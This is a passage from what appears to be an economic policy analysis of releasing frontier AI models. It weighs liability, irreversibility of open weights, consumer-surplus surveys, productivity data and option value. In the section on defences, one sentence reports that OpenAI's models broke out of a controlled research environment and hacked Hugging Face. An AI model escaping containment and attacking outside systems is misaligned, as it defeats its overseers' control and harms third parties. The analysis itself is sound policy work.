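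Much of the officials' case is also about speed. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports Sacks's warning that America could lose a lead of six to nine months through overregulation. That risk would be a reason to hurry even if officials could forecast every use of a model. Sacks comes closer to Hayek when he writes that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

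### Unpredictable benefits and large benefits

People who hold this view often conflate two claims, that nobody can forecast a model's benefits and that everyone should presume they will be large. Thierer makes both claims, arguing that people discover better ways of doing things only through trial and error, and that the upsides of innovation "almost always outweigh" the downsides.

Ignorance alone does not justify moving from one claim to the other. The clerk's discovery was unforeseeable, but so is the trick a fraudster will discover next month, and the fraudster also has knowledge of time and place that regulators lack. If nobody can forecast the uses or the abuses, nobody knows which will be larger.

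Trial and error can produce a large net benefit even when nobody can predict which uses of a model will work, because people keep the ones that do and drop the rest. Suppose people try 100 new uses, of which half would gain the user £10 million a year and half would lose the user the same amount. If everyone had to continue with every use, the total would be zero. If users abandon each bad one after losing £1 million, they gain £500 million in the first year and lose £50 million, which leaves £450 million.

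But the users in the example stop because they bear the losses themselves. Suppose one of the 50 profitable uses also costs other people £1 billion a year. Its user has no reason to stop, and the total falls to minus £550 million. Trial and error also works only when losses are small enough that people can survive them and learn from them. There is therefore good reason to presume large benefits from note-taking and payroll, but little reason to presume them from uses that harm outsiders or could cause a catastrophe.

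Thierer could still point out that most general technologies have turned out well. That is evidence, but using it to predict how a new technology will turn out is a forecast, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that forecasting is hopeless. It also provides little evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a technology that had caused it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

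Waiting to see what a technology does also has a drawback, which Collingridge (1980) described in *The social control of technology* as part of a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't predict its social effects. By the time they can see the effects, society depends on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only as people deploy them widely. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it develops quickly, works in ways that are hard to inspect, and spreads across many sectors at once.

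Thierer objects, in an essay quoted in the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, that the dilemma implies a solution, which is to control technologies while they are young. He is right that early control has a serious defect, because regulators would be acting when they know least. But people can accept the dilemma without favoring early control. Collingridge himself wanted people to choose technologies that they could still change after adopting them, and didn't look to better forecasting for a remedy.

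The dilemma is therefore less serious for a model whose release the developer can reverse. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can add a filter, suspend a user or withdraw the model. Withdrawal will harm customers who have built products on the model, and more so as time passes, but the developer can still do it. The developer can therefore treat the release as an experiment and stop it if the results are bad.

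Published weights are different, because a copy is an ordinary computer file. Its owner can run it offline and can often undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. If the developer deletes the original, every other copy still works, and a single surviving copy is enough to make more. Even the AI Frontiers commentary concedes that open models "may be impossible to withdraw from circulation" if somebody discovers a danger after release. The developer can use what it learns to improve its next model, but it can't correct the one it has published. (Economists have formal models of learning when a step is irreversible.)

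Reversibility is a matter of degree for both kinds of release. An open model may become less dangerous as defences improve. A developer that withdraws a hosted model can't recall a virus already made with its help or recover stolen weights.

### Liability after the fact

Holders of this view still want companies to answer for harm. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies and opposes an approval process that would supersede it. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, and a court can judge the harm once the facts are known, so no official has to predict it. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply strict product liability to standalone software, so an injured person will have to show a defect but won't have to prove that the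 maker was careless.

This is a good answer for moderate losses, but it weakens when the loss exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion releases the model from the earlier break-even example, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic, an expected loss to society of $16 billion a year. The company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $1.5 billion a year. If a safeguard would remove the whole risk for $5 billion a year, it would be worthwhile for society, but the company would spend more on it than it would save in expected liability. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though insurers also have limited funds. The threat of prison might also deter executives, but it wouldn't compensate anyone.

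Supporters also disagree about how far liability should reach. The AI Frontiers commentary complains that state proposals to hold developers liable for misuse by third parties would put open developers at a disadvantage, because they can't control what others do with their models. The complaint is fair, but liability that excludes such misuse does little to discourage developers from publishing a model that is easy to misuse. Sacks would add some transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report.

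### Defences outside the model

The commentary relies more on defences that don't depend on the model. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. These measures also work against stolen and foreign models, which one country's release rules can't stop, so they are worth having whether or not one supports open weights.

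Defences work best against harms spread across many small incidents. If banks stop 99% of attempted frauds, they prevent about 99% of the losses, and they can study the rest to improve their checks. If similar defences stop 99% of attempts to start a pandemic, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed, and one success may kill millions.

The defences also have to be ready in time. In August 2025 the commentary argued that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Kahn reports that within a year OpenAI's models had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had judged that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks. A developer can restrict a hosted model while others repair their systems, but it can't do this once it has published the model's weights,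 so somebody has to check the defences before release. The commentary partly accepts this, since it would let governments require independent evaluations and a documented release decision if necessary. These requirements would cover the model's risks and still leave its users to discover the benefits.

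## How far present benefits can be measured, and who receives them

People can study the benefits users already get even if they disagree about whether a developer should have to prove benefit before release. By late 2025, 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Economists have tried to measure its benefits by offering users money to go without it, searching national statistics for its effects, and timing people working with and without it.

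### Paying people to go without

The price of a free service doesn't measure its value, so economists ask how much people would have to be paid to give it up. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for a month in return for one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of users who refuse each sum forms a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user. Users who give up a paid tool also save the subscription fee, so their answers already exclude what they pay and measure consumer surplus.

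Two of the authors, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, had published an earlier estimate in the Wall Street Journal. In a passage reprinted in *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they put Americans' gain from generative AI in 2024 at about $97 billion, against roughly $7 billion of US revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Slides from a talk by Collis give the arithmetic:

82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months ≈ $97 billion

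That is about 0.33% of US output, according to the economics blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025). The estimate may be too high for 2024, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues later reported that the same $98 came from their July 2025 survey. A smaller survey in December 2024 found that half of users would accept about 50 cents.

The slides also show that the value is spread unevenly. About 44% of users would give up AI for a month for $1, while 12% would refuse $400. Joining the points on the curve with straight lines gives an area of $98 up to $400. Half of that area lies above $150, a sum that nearly three-quarters of users would accept, so most of the total comes from the minority who would refuse it.

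The latest figure, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026.

| | 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US users, millions | 82.3 | 98.8 | 115.3 | More than in March |
| Average value per user, $ a month | 98 | 98 | 124.50 | Slightly less than in March |
| Consumer surplus, $ billion a year | 97 | 116 | 172 | 183 |

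These totals depend heavily on the users with the highest valuations. The median user wanted only $11.40, but the average was $124.50. In March 2026, 12% of users refused even $500. The calculation counts each of them at exactly $500, and they account for about $60 of the average. If they would really have held out for $1,000, the national total would be about $255 billion. If they would have accepted $100 in a real offer, it would be $106 billion. The offers were hypothetical, so nobody knows which is closer.

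The one-month limit may also lead to an underestimate of the value, because a person can postpone a month's work with AI but not a year's. The compensation for a year without AI might therefore be more than twelve times the compensation for a month.

### From time saved to national output

Economists estimate the effect on the whole economy with a rule known as Hulten's theorem. For a small improvement, the gain in total factor productivity, which is output from a given amount of labour and equipment, is roughly

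share of output affected × cost saving on that share

If bookkeeping makes up 2% of an economy's costs and software makes it 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same goods with 0.2% fewer resources.

Daron Acemoglu used the rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took about 20% of US work to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, which is 4.6% of output. Trials of AI in writing and customer service suggested a saving of 27% in labour costs, or 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole ten years. In the 2024 US economy, 0.66% is about $190 billion a year, twice Collis and Brynjolfsson's figure for consumers, though people often cite the estimate as dismissive of AI. The estimate rests on trials of early models, from before most programmers had AI agents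 that could carry out long tasks by themselves.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applies the same rule with much larger inputs. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user spent on it. It estimated that the average task would have taken 1.4 hours and that AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic then weighted each task by its share of US wages.

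| | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on savings | Controlled trials | Claude's own estimates |
| Saving on affected tasks | 27% of labour cost | About 80% of time |
| Adoption within ten years | 23% of exposed work | Everyone, for every task in the sample |
| Labour productivity | Not the main estimate | 1.8% a year |
| Total factor productivity | 0.66% over ten years | 1.1% a year, or about 11% over ten years |

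The second estimate is about 17 times the first, partly because of how Anthropic calculates gains from large time savings. It uses logarithms, so a task that takes a fifth of the time counts as a gain of ln 5, or about 1.6, which is twice the 0.8 that an 80% saving might suggest.

Claude's time estimates are the weak point in Anthropic's calculation. Anthropic checked them against 1,000 software tasks with recorded times and found a correlation of 0.44, not far below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But this tests only Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI. The chat doesn't show how long a lawyer later spends checking Claude's draft, and the time she saves depends on that. Anthropic later reduced its productivity estimate to about 1.0 percentage point a year to allow for unreliable answers, according to gend.co's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a page by a software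 vendor. Anthropic also assumed that models wouldn't improve for ten years, which makes the estimate too low.

Saved time is also only a benefit if it goes into something useful. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist, notes that some workers use AI to produce low-quality text that colleagues must then correct. It compares AI with electric motors, which did little for factories until owners redesigned their floor plans decades later. By that comparison, today's productivity figures could be disappointing even if the eventual gain is large.

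### What the national statistics show in 2026

US output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was lower. Since the end of 2019, growth has averaged 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% average of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

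It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Syverson (2026) finds that the timing is evidence against AI being the only initial cause, because productivity growth sped up in mid-2022, when AI investment was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often then. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found faster productivity growth in industries that had adopted more AI. But a few industries accounted for most of the national gain, and AI adoption explained little of the shift.

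Total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. The first figure, cited in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, is a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. Total factor productivity is closer to what the net-benefit test should measure. A company can raise output per hour by buying more equipment, but only the gain beyond the equipment's cost makes society better off.

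Economists read these numbers differently. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, told clients that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data," as Fortune (2026) reported in February. A month later, Imas changed his mind and wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised data had begun to show gains from AI. Researchers at the Federal Reserve, quoted in a later article by Fortune (2026), warn that a long period of high growth usually becomes obvious only in hindsight. An effect of $190 billion a year would be easy to miss. Spread over ten years, Acemoglu's 0.66% is less than 0.07% a year, while statisticians revised the official estimate for a single year by 0.3 percentage points.

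### Feeling faster and being faster

Controlled trials separate the effect of AI from everything else in the economy by randomly assigning people to work with or without it and comparing the results. People still repeat one early trial's finding that programmers finish tasks 55% faster with GitHub's Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, traces that figure to a single exercise of about two hours in which 95 developers built a simple web server.

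Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a more realistic trial at METR, the organisation that criticised Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing a bug, on software they knew well. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI for each job. The programmers defined the jobs before the flip, so they couldn't make themselves look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

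| Change in time per job with AI | |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| AI researchers' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The programmers misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points, although they had just done the work. The trial shows that a sincere report of time saved can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. It doesn't show that AI slows people down in general, because these programmers knew their projects better than almost anyone and used tools from early 2025.

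In its follow-up, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, starting in August 2025. The ten who had taken part in the earlier study were now 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers were 4% faster, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

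The experiment became harder to run as programmers came to value the tools more. Records of finished work don't give a clear estimate of the benefit either. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's staff, summarises earlier research that found anything from no effect to 40% more completed code changes, as well as large early gains that faded within months.

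METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers and researchers, about their speed and the value of what they produced. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher may take an hour instead of a week to build a dashboard that she would never have bothered to make before. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also looked at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It found public work for two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

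These errors matter for the choice experiments too. The programmers in the first trial believed AI saved them a fifth of their time, so they would presumably have wanted money to give it up. An economist would then have recorded a benefit from a tool that was slowing them down. Some of that benefit could still be real, since people may enjoy work more with AI even when it takes longer. METR's respondents said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their tools for that month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the value. It now suggests actually taking away some respondents' access.

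### What a positive figure can hide

Consumer surplus leaves out spillovers. A fraudster who would need to be paid $500 to give up his chatbot for a month adds $500 to that month's total, the same as a nurse who values hers equally, and the measure doesn't subtract his victims' losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the omission and mention digital addiction, lost expertise and changes in the pace of scientific discovery.

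National statistics, by contrast, miss most of the value to people who use AI free of charge, and they can count damage as a gain. If a city pays contractors to rebuild its computer systems after a cyberattack, the payment adds to measured output. The survey estimates and national statistics also overlap, so an analyst can't simply add them. Nearly half of the users in the March 2026 survey used AI at work, and the value they put on it probably includes some of the output that national statistics already count.

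When people compete with each other, their private benefits can cancel out, even if they report them accurately. Suppose 100 people apply for one job, and each would want $20 to give up using AI for the application, because the other 99 will use it. A survey would record $2,000 of benefit. But if all 100 gave it up together, one of them would still get the job, and the only losses would be some extra effort and perhaps a slightly worse choice by the employer. Something similar can happen when students compete for grades or companies compete for the same customers.

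In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it. The average answer was $59. But on average they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave at the same time. For Instagram, students wanted $47 to leave alone and would have paid $10 to have everyone leave. An ordinary choice experiment measures only the value of staying when others stay, so it would show a large consumer surplus from a product that its average user would pay to have everyone give up.

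People use TikTok partly because their friends do, but the same may not be true of chatbots. A woman who asks Claude to explain her biopsy report gains just as much if nobody else uses it. The Stanford surveys measure only how much a person would want to be paid to give up AI while others keep it, so they can't separate her kind of use from the job applicants'. Adding a question about everyone giving it up together would help.

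### Why a figure for generative AI is not a figure for one model

All the surplus estimates above compare having every AI tool with having none. Assessing one model means comparing having every tool with having all but that one, and this difference can be much smaller. Suppose someone values having one good assistant at $100 a month and having two at $105. She loses $5 a month if either disappears, but $105 if both do. An analyst who split the $105 equally between the two developers would credit each with $52.50, more than ten times what its model adds.

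The surveys suggest that many people are in her position. The average respondent had used 2.6 AI products in the previous month, and the value people placed on access to AI didn't differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. After adjusting for other differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used several tools didn't value access more than those who used one. They think this may indicate that the average user can easily replace one tool with another.

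The share of AI's value that users would lose without one particular model could decide the earlier break-even example, in which a model had to deliver more than $160 a year per user to outweigh the pandemic risk it added. AI as a whole is worth $124.50 a month to the average user, or $1,494 a year. If users would lose a tenth of that value without the model, it contributes $149 and narrowly fails, leaving aside any benefit to businesses or other people. If they would lose a fifth, it contributes $299 and passes. The surveys didn't measure the loss of a single model.

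The benefit of new versions is also hard to measure. Between March and July 2026, the average value per user fell slightly even though developers released stronger models. This is only weak evidence that the improvements were worth little to consumers, because new users may have valued AI less than established users did and lowered the average.

Businesses may lose more than consumers if they are cut off from the best models. Kahn reports that the British government began assessing how much such a loss would damage its economy after the Trump administration temporarily restricted Fable 5. Such an assessment could be more useful for judging frontier models than another survey about AI in general, because British companies could still use older and open models.

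### Who gains and who loses

Collis calculates that consumers received about 93% of the gains from generative AI in 2024, by dividing their $97 billion gain by the sum of that gain and vendors' $7 billion in revenue. But vendors' revenue has to cover their costs, so it isn't the same as their gain. The calculation also leaves out the benefits to businesses that use AI. Those businesses have become much more important since then. By August 2026, Kahn reports, Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $65 billion a year, partly because of demand for its coding tools.

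Heavy use is concentrated among people who are already advantaged. In a poll of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that the 6% who used AI daily both at work and at home were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated. In the choice experiments, frequent use was the strongest predictor of value, while income was only weakly related to how much compensation users wanted.

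The differences between countries are larger. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population, while Nigeria's was only 0.2 times. Claude is only one product, so these numbers don't measure overall AI use in either country, but a calculation based on American users is very weak evidence of how much Nigerians benefit.

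Workers can lose even when society as a whole gains. Suppose a client replaces a translator it paid $50,000 a year with $5,000 worth of AI. If she finds another job at $40,000, she loses $10,000 and the client gains $45,000, so society gains $35,000. Most of her old salary was a transfer, because the client keeps money she used to receive and she is free to do other work. If she spends the year unemployed, the client still gains $45,000 but she loses $50,000, so society is $5,000 worse off unless she values the free time. Whether a lost job counts as a cost or a transfer therefore depends mostly on what happens to the worker afterwards. The calculation leaves out how unemployment affects her health and her sense of being useful.

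In the year to the third quarter of 2026, US hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Workers received 52.7% of output, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. This fits the expectation that the owners of capital will take most of the gains from AI, but other factors also affect workers' share, and we can't tell from this figure how much AI contributed.

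To give more weight to a poor person's dollar, an analyst can multiply each gain or loss by

(reference income ÷ person's income)^η

where η sets how strongly to favour the poor. Suppose a model brings $12 billion to people earning $100,000 and costs people earning $25,000 a total of $5 billion. Unweighted, the result is a gain of $7 billion. With a reference income of $50,000 and η equal to 1, the gains count half and the losses double, so the result is 6 − 10, or minus $4 billion. At 1.3, a value the UK Treasury has used, it is about minus $7 billion.

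Weighting can help the case for a model just as much. A free diagnosis worth $1 to a farmer who earns $2,500 would count as $20. Weights would probably also raise the estimated American consumer surplus, because poorer users in the surveys wanted nearly as much compensation as richer ones. Using no weights is equivalent to setting η to zero.

### What people expect

Most Americans don't expect AI to benefit them personally. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 24% thought it would, while 43% thought it would harm them. Among the AI experts Pew questioned, 76% expected to benefit. Opinions in both groups may have changed since, and the experts' careers depend on AI.

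Anthropic's later and much larger poll didn't ask that question, but it found more fear of some harms than most other polls would lead one to dismiss as marginal: 64% of respondents worried about job losses and 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves. Daily users at work worried less about losing jobs than people who never used AI there, by 54% to 70%. Experience may have reassured them, or the people who were least worried may have been the first to try it. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, the lowest figure for any institution in the poll. (Anthropic published this about its own industry, which makes it easier to believe.)

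Such pessimism can coexist with a consumer surplus of $183 billion. A translator may find a chatbot useful every day and still think its spread will put her out of work. Only about a quarter of Americans in the poll said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared the next day, which is consistent with the small value the median user puts on it.

People mostly hope for other benefits. Asked to choose three hopes from a list of 17, 48% of respondents included curing diseases such as cancer, more than chose any other item. Amodei conceded in August 2026 that companies were still far from this. Replying on X to the investor Gavin Baker, who had accused him of turning the public against AI, he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He added that the fault was entirely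 the companies' and that marketing wouldn't win back the public's trust. His admission is consistent with large everyday benefits, since the surveys and trials measure help with writing, code and finding information. But a developer that cites future cures to justify a serious risk can't use those measurements as evidence that the cures will come.

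## Whether future applications can be valued in advance

Developers' largest claims of benefit depend on uses of AI that nobody has invented yet, such as a cure for cancer. The main economic reason to expect such uses comes from the theory of general-purpose technologies, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in the 1990s. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads people in other industries to invent things that depend on it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg used the term "innovational complementarities" to describe how improvements in the technology make research more productive in the industries that use it.

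If AI is a technology of this kind, most of its value won't be visible when a developer releases a model. A drug company might immediately save $1 million a year on paperwork, and an economist can measure that. If its chemists find a drug ten years later with the model's help, that drug would be worth far more, but no survey of today's users can include it.

AI's wide use doesn't prove that it is a general-purpose technology. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, worried that the concept was "getting out of hand", because economists had applied it to things as different as the waterwheel, lasers and the factory system. They doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

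### The delay between invention and gain

Thomas Edison built power stations in Manhattan and London in 1881. By 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. David and Wright put the share of electric power in manufacturing at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades, US manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year, and then between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year.

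Factory owners first used electric motors to turn the shafts and belts that steam engines had turned, so the factory hardly changed. The large savings came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others. But few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked, and electricity from regional power stations became cheap only after about 1914.

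Someone who predicted in 1881 that electricity would transform manufacturing would have been right, but about 40 years early. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1 of benefit 40 years away counts as 31 cents today.

David and Wright attribute the surge of the 1920s to electricity combined with other changes. The end of mass immigration from Europe left industrial wages 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier, and employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Ford had also openly taught other companies its assembly-line methods. An analyst who credited the whole surge to electricity would therefore overestimate its effect.

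Paul David's *Computer and Dynamo* drew the parallel with computers, whose effect on productivity also seemed disappointing at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) attributes part of such a delay to measurement error. Suppose a firm takes 10 of its 100 workers off their normal jobs to reorganise its work around AI. Its output falls while its wage bill stays the same, so statisticians record lower productivity, even though the 10 workers are building something valuable. When the new arrangements pay off, statisticians count the extra output but not the investment that produced it, so they overestimate productivity growth.

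Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If a dollar spent on computers is associated with a rise of more than a dollar in a firm's market value, they attribute the excess to the training and reorganisation that came with them. In the journal version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) found that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level after counting this kind of investment.

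The J-curve theory makes claims about AI hard to test. We would expect weak productivity figures today whether or not large gains are coming, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list unfounded technological promise as a rival explanation for the slow growth of the 2010s. Share prices can't settle the question, because they already reflect investors' guesses about AI's future uses. Anyone who relies on the J-curve to defend a model should therefore give a date by which the gains should appear.

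### How much of the value innovators keep

William Nordhaus's 2004 paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. That figure counts only profits above a normal return on investment. Rivals copied the innovations and prices fell, so most of the value went to customers.

Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create can't reliably be used to infer a model's benefit to society from its developer's profit. By that method, $2 billion of extra profit would imply that society gained $100 billion. But the 2% is an average over an entire economy for half a century, and the share for a single product can be far from it. The method would also give a value of zero to a very useful model whose developer only broke even. The estimate does support the weaker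 claim that a successful innovator's profits usually understate the benefits to everyone else. A developer may bear an equally small share of the harm its model causes.

### Ways to estimate an uninvented use

An analyst can start with a reference class, a group of past technologies that resemble the new one. Electricity raised annual productivity growth in US manufacturing by more than four percentage points for a decade, if it is credited with the whole increase. Including only successful technologies would make the estimate too high. Promoters of civil nuclear power in the 1950s expected it to make electricity almost free, so it belongs in the class as much as the electric motor does. If only one in three technologies with such high expectations had matched electricity's gain, and the analyst counted the others as zero, the expected gain would be a third of electricity's.

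Another approach is to ask experts, but their answers vary widely. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to US growth from 2023 to 2040. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, the low figure would make it about 10% larger by 2040 than it would have been, and the high figure about 80% larger. Acemoglu's own estimate is lower than either, at 0.66% over ten years. Experts can also be wrong about work that people already do, as the economists were who forecast the result of METR's programming trial.

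Assigning probabilities to scenarios at least shows where analysts disagree. Suppose an analyst gives a 60% chance that a model's future uses will be worth nothing, a 30% chance that they will be worth $50 billion a year, and a 10% chance that they will be worth $1 trillion a year. The expected value is $115 billion a year, of which $100 billion comes from the least likely scenario. If a sceptic lowers that 10% to 2% and raises the chance of no value to 68%, the expected value falls to $35 billion a year. As with the pandemic estimates, the result depends mostly on a small probability that nobody can measure.

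The size of a problem limits the benefit of solving it, and an analyst can usually find that limit without forecasting. If a disease kills 500,000 people a year, a treatment can't save more than that each year. This limit helps analysts reject exaggerated claims about a particular problem. It is much less useful when a developer claims that AI will cure most diseases, because about 60 million people die every year and almost any claim would be below that number.

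### A treatment that arrives a year early

Suppose the same disease has no good treatment, and a model might help researchers to find one a year sooner. The treatment would prevent 40% of deaths among the patients who get it, and would eventually reach half of them. If the whole rollout moves forward by a year, the gain adds up to one year of prevented deaths:

500,000 × 40% × 50% = 100,000 lives

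This gain happens once, not every year. The analyst then multiplies it by the probability that the model brings the treatment forward and by the model's share of the credit.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved if the treatment arrives a year early | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Probability that it does | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Model's share of the credit | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Expected lives saved | 50 | 2,000 | 25,000 |
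| Value at $10 million a life | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $250 billion |

The high estimate is 500 times the low one, even though the disease and the treatment are the same in all three columns. Discounting has a small effect by comparison. If the treatment is 15 years away, a 3% discount rate cuts the central value from $20 billion to about $13 billion.

The model's share of the credit is the hardest input to estimate. The treatment will also need chemists, trial volunteers and funding for the trials. If each is essential, removing any one would lose the whole year, so shares calculated that way would add up to far more than 100%. Historians have the same trouble dividing credit for the 1920s surge between electric motors and high wages.

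A cleaner method is to estimate how much later the treatment would arrive without this particular model. If researchers would have used a rival's model and lost two and a half months, this model has brought the treatment forward by about a fifth of a year, so 20% is roughly right. An analyst who has estimated the delay this way shouldn't also multiply by a share of the credit, because that would reduce the benefit twice for the same reason.

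### When waiting has a value

The analyst can revise these numbers later, when more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice of whether to develop a wilderness when development can't be undone and people will learn more over time about what the wilderness is worth. Keeping it intact has an extra value because people can still use what they learn. The OECD defines this extra value, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

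The argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, but it also matters how people learn. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Some information about a new AI model does arrive without release, such as laboratory test results, but people discover many of its uses and abuses only after release.

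Suppose a model has a useful life of two years and brings $10 billion of benefit a year. There is a 20% chance that it also causes $45 billion of harm a year, so its expected net benefit is $1 billion a year. The developer can release the model now or wait a year. The developer can also choose between publishing the weights, which is irreversible, and hosting the model on its own computers, which lets it withdraw the model if it proves harmful.

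| Expected net benefit over two years, $ billion | The truth emerges after a year anyway | The truth emerges only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 2 | 2 |
| Wait a year, then decide whether to publish | 8 | 1 |
| Host the model now, and withdraw it if harmful | 9 | 9 |
| Wait a year, then decide whether to host | 8 | 1 |

If people will learn whether the model is safe even without using it, a developer that waits before publishing gives up the first year but has an 80% chance of learning that the model is safe and earning $10 billion in the second. The second year is then worth $8 billion on average, compared with $1 billion without the information, so the quasi-option value is $7 billion. If people can learn only by using the model, they learn nothing while the developer waits, and the developer does better to release it. Hosting the model first is the best choice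 in both cases, because its users produce the information and the developer can still act on it.

Option value can therefore support either release or delay, and a developer that appeals to it should explain what people will learn and how. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied on the value of keeping potentially beneficial activities open but explained neither. Delay can also be irreversible for patients who die in the meantime. Keeping some other options open requires giving up much less. For example, *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should now build the capacity to regulate AI, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it.

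The table also assumes that society survives the first year's harm and can learn from it. If the harm is human extinction, hosting the model gives no protection, because nobody will be left to withdraw it.

### A model in which caution grows with the stakes

Acemoglu and Lensman turned this reasoning into a model of a whole economy. Every industry uses an old technology and can switch to a new one, whose quality grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that will eventually cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the industries using the new technology won't be able to switch back and will keep causing damage. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, since a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

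Society learns simply by waiting. If μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then each year without one lowers μ at the rate

λ × μ × (1 − μ)

An industry should switch when its gain from using the new technology now exceeds

μ × λ × η × (loss if it can't switch back)

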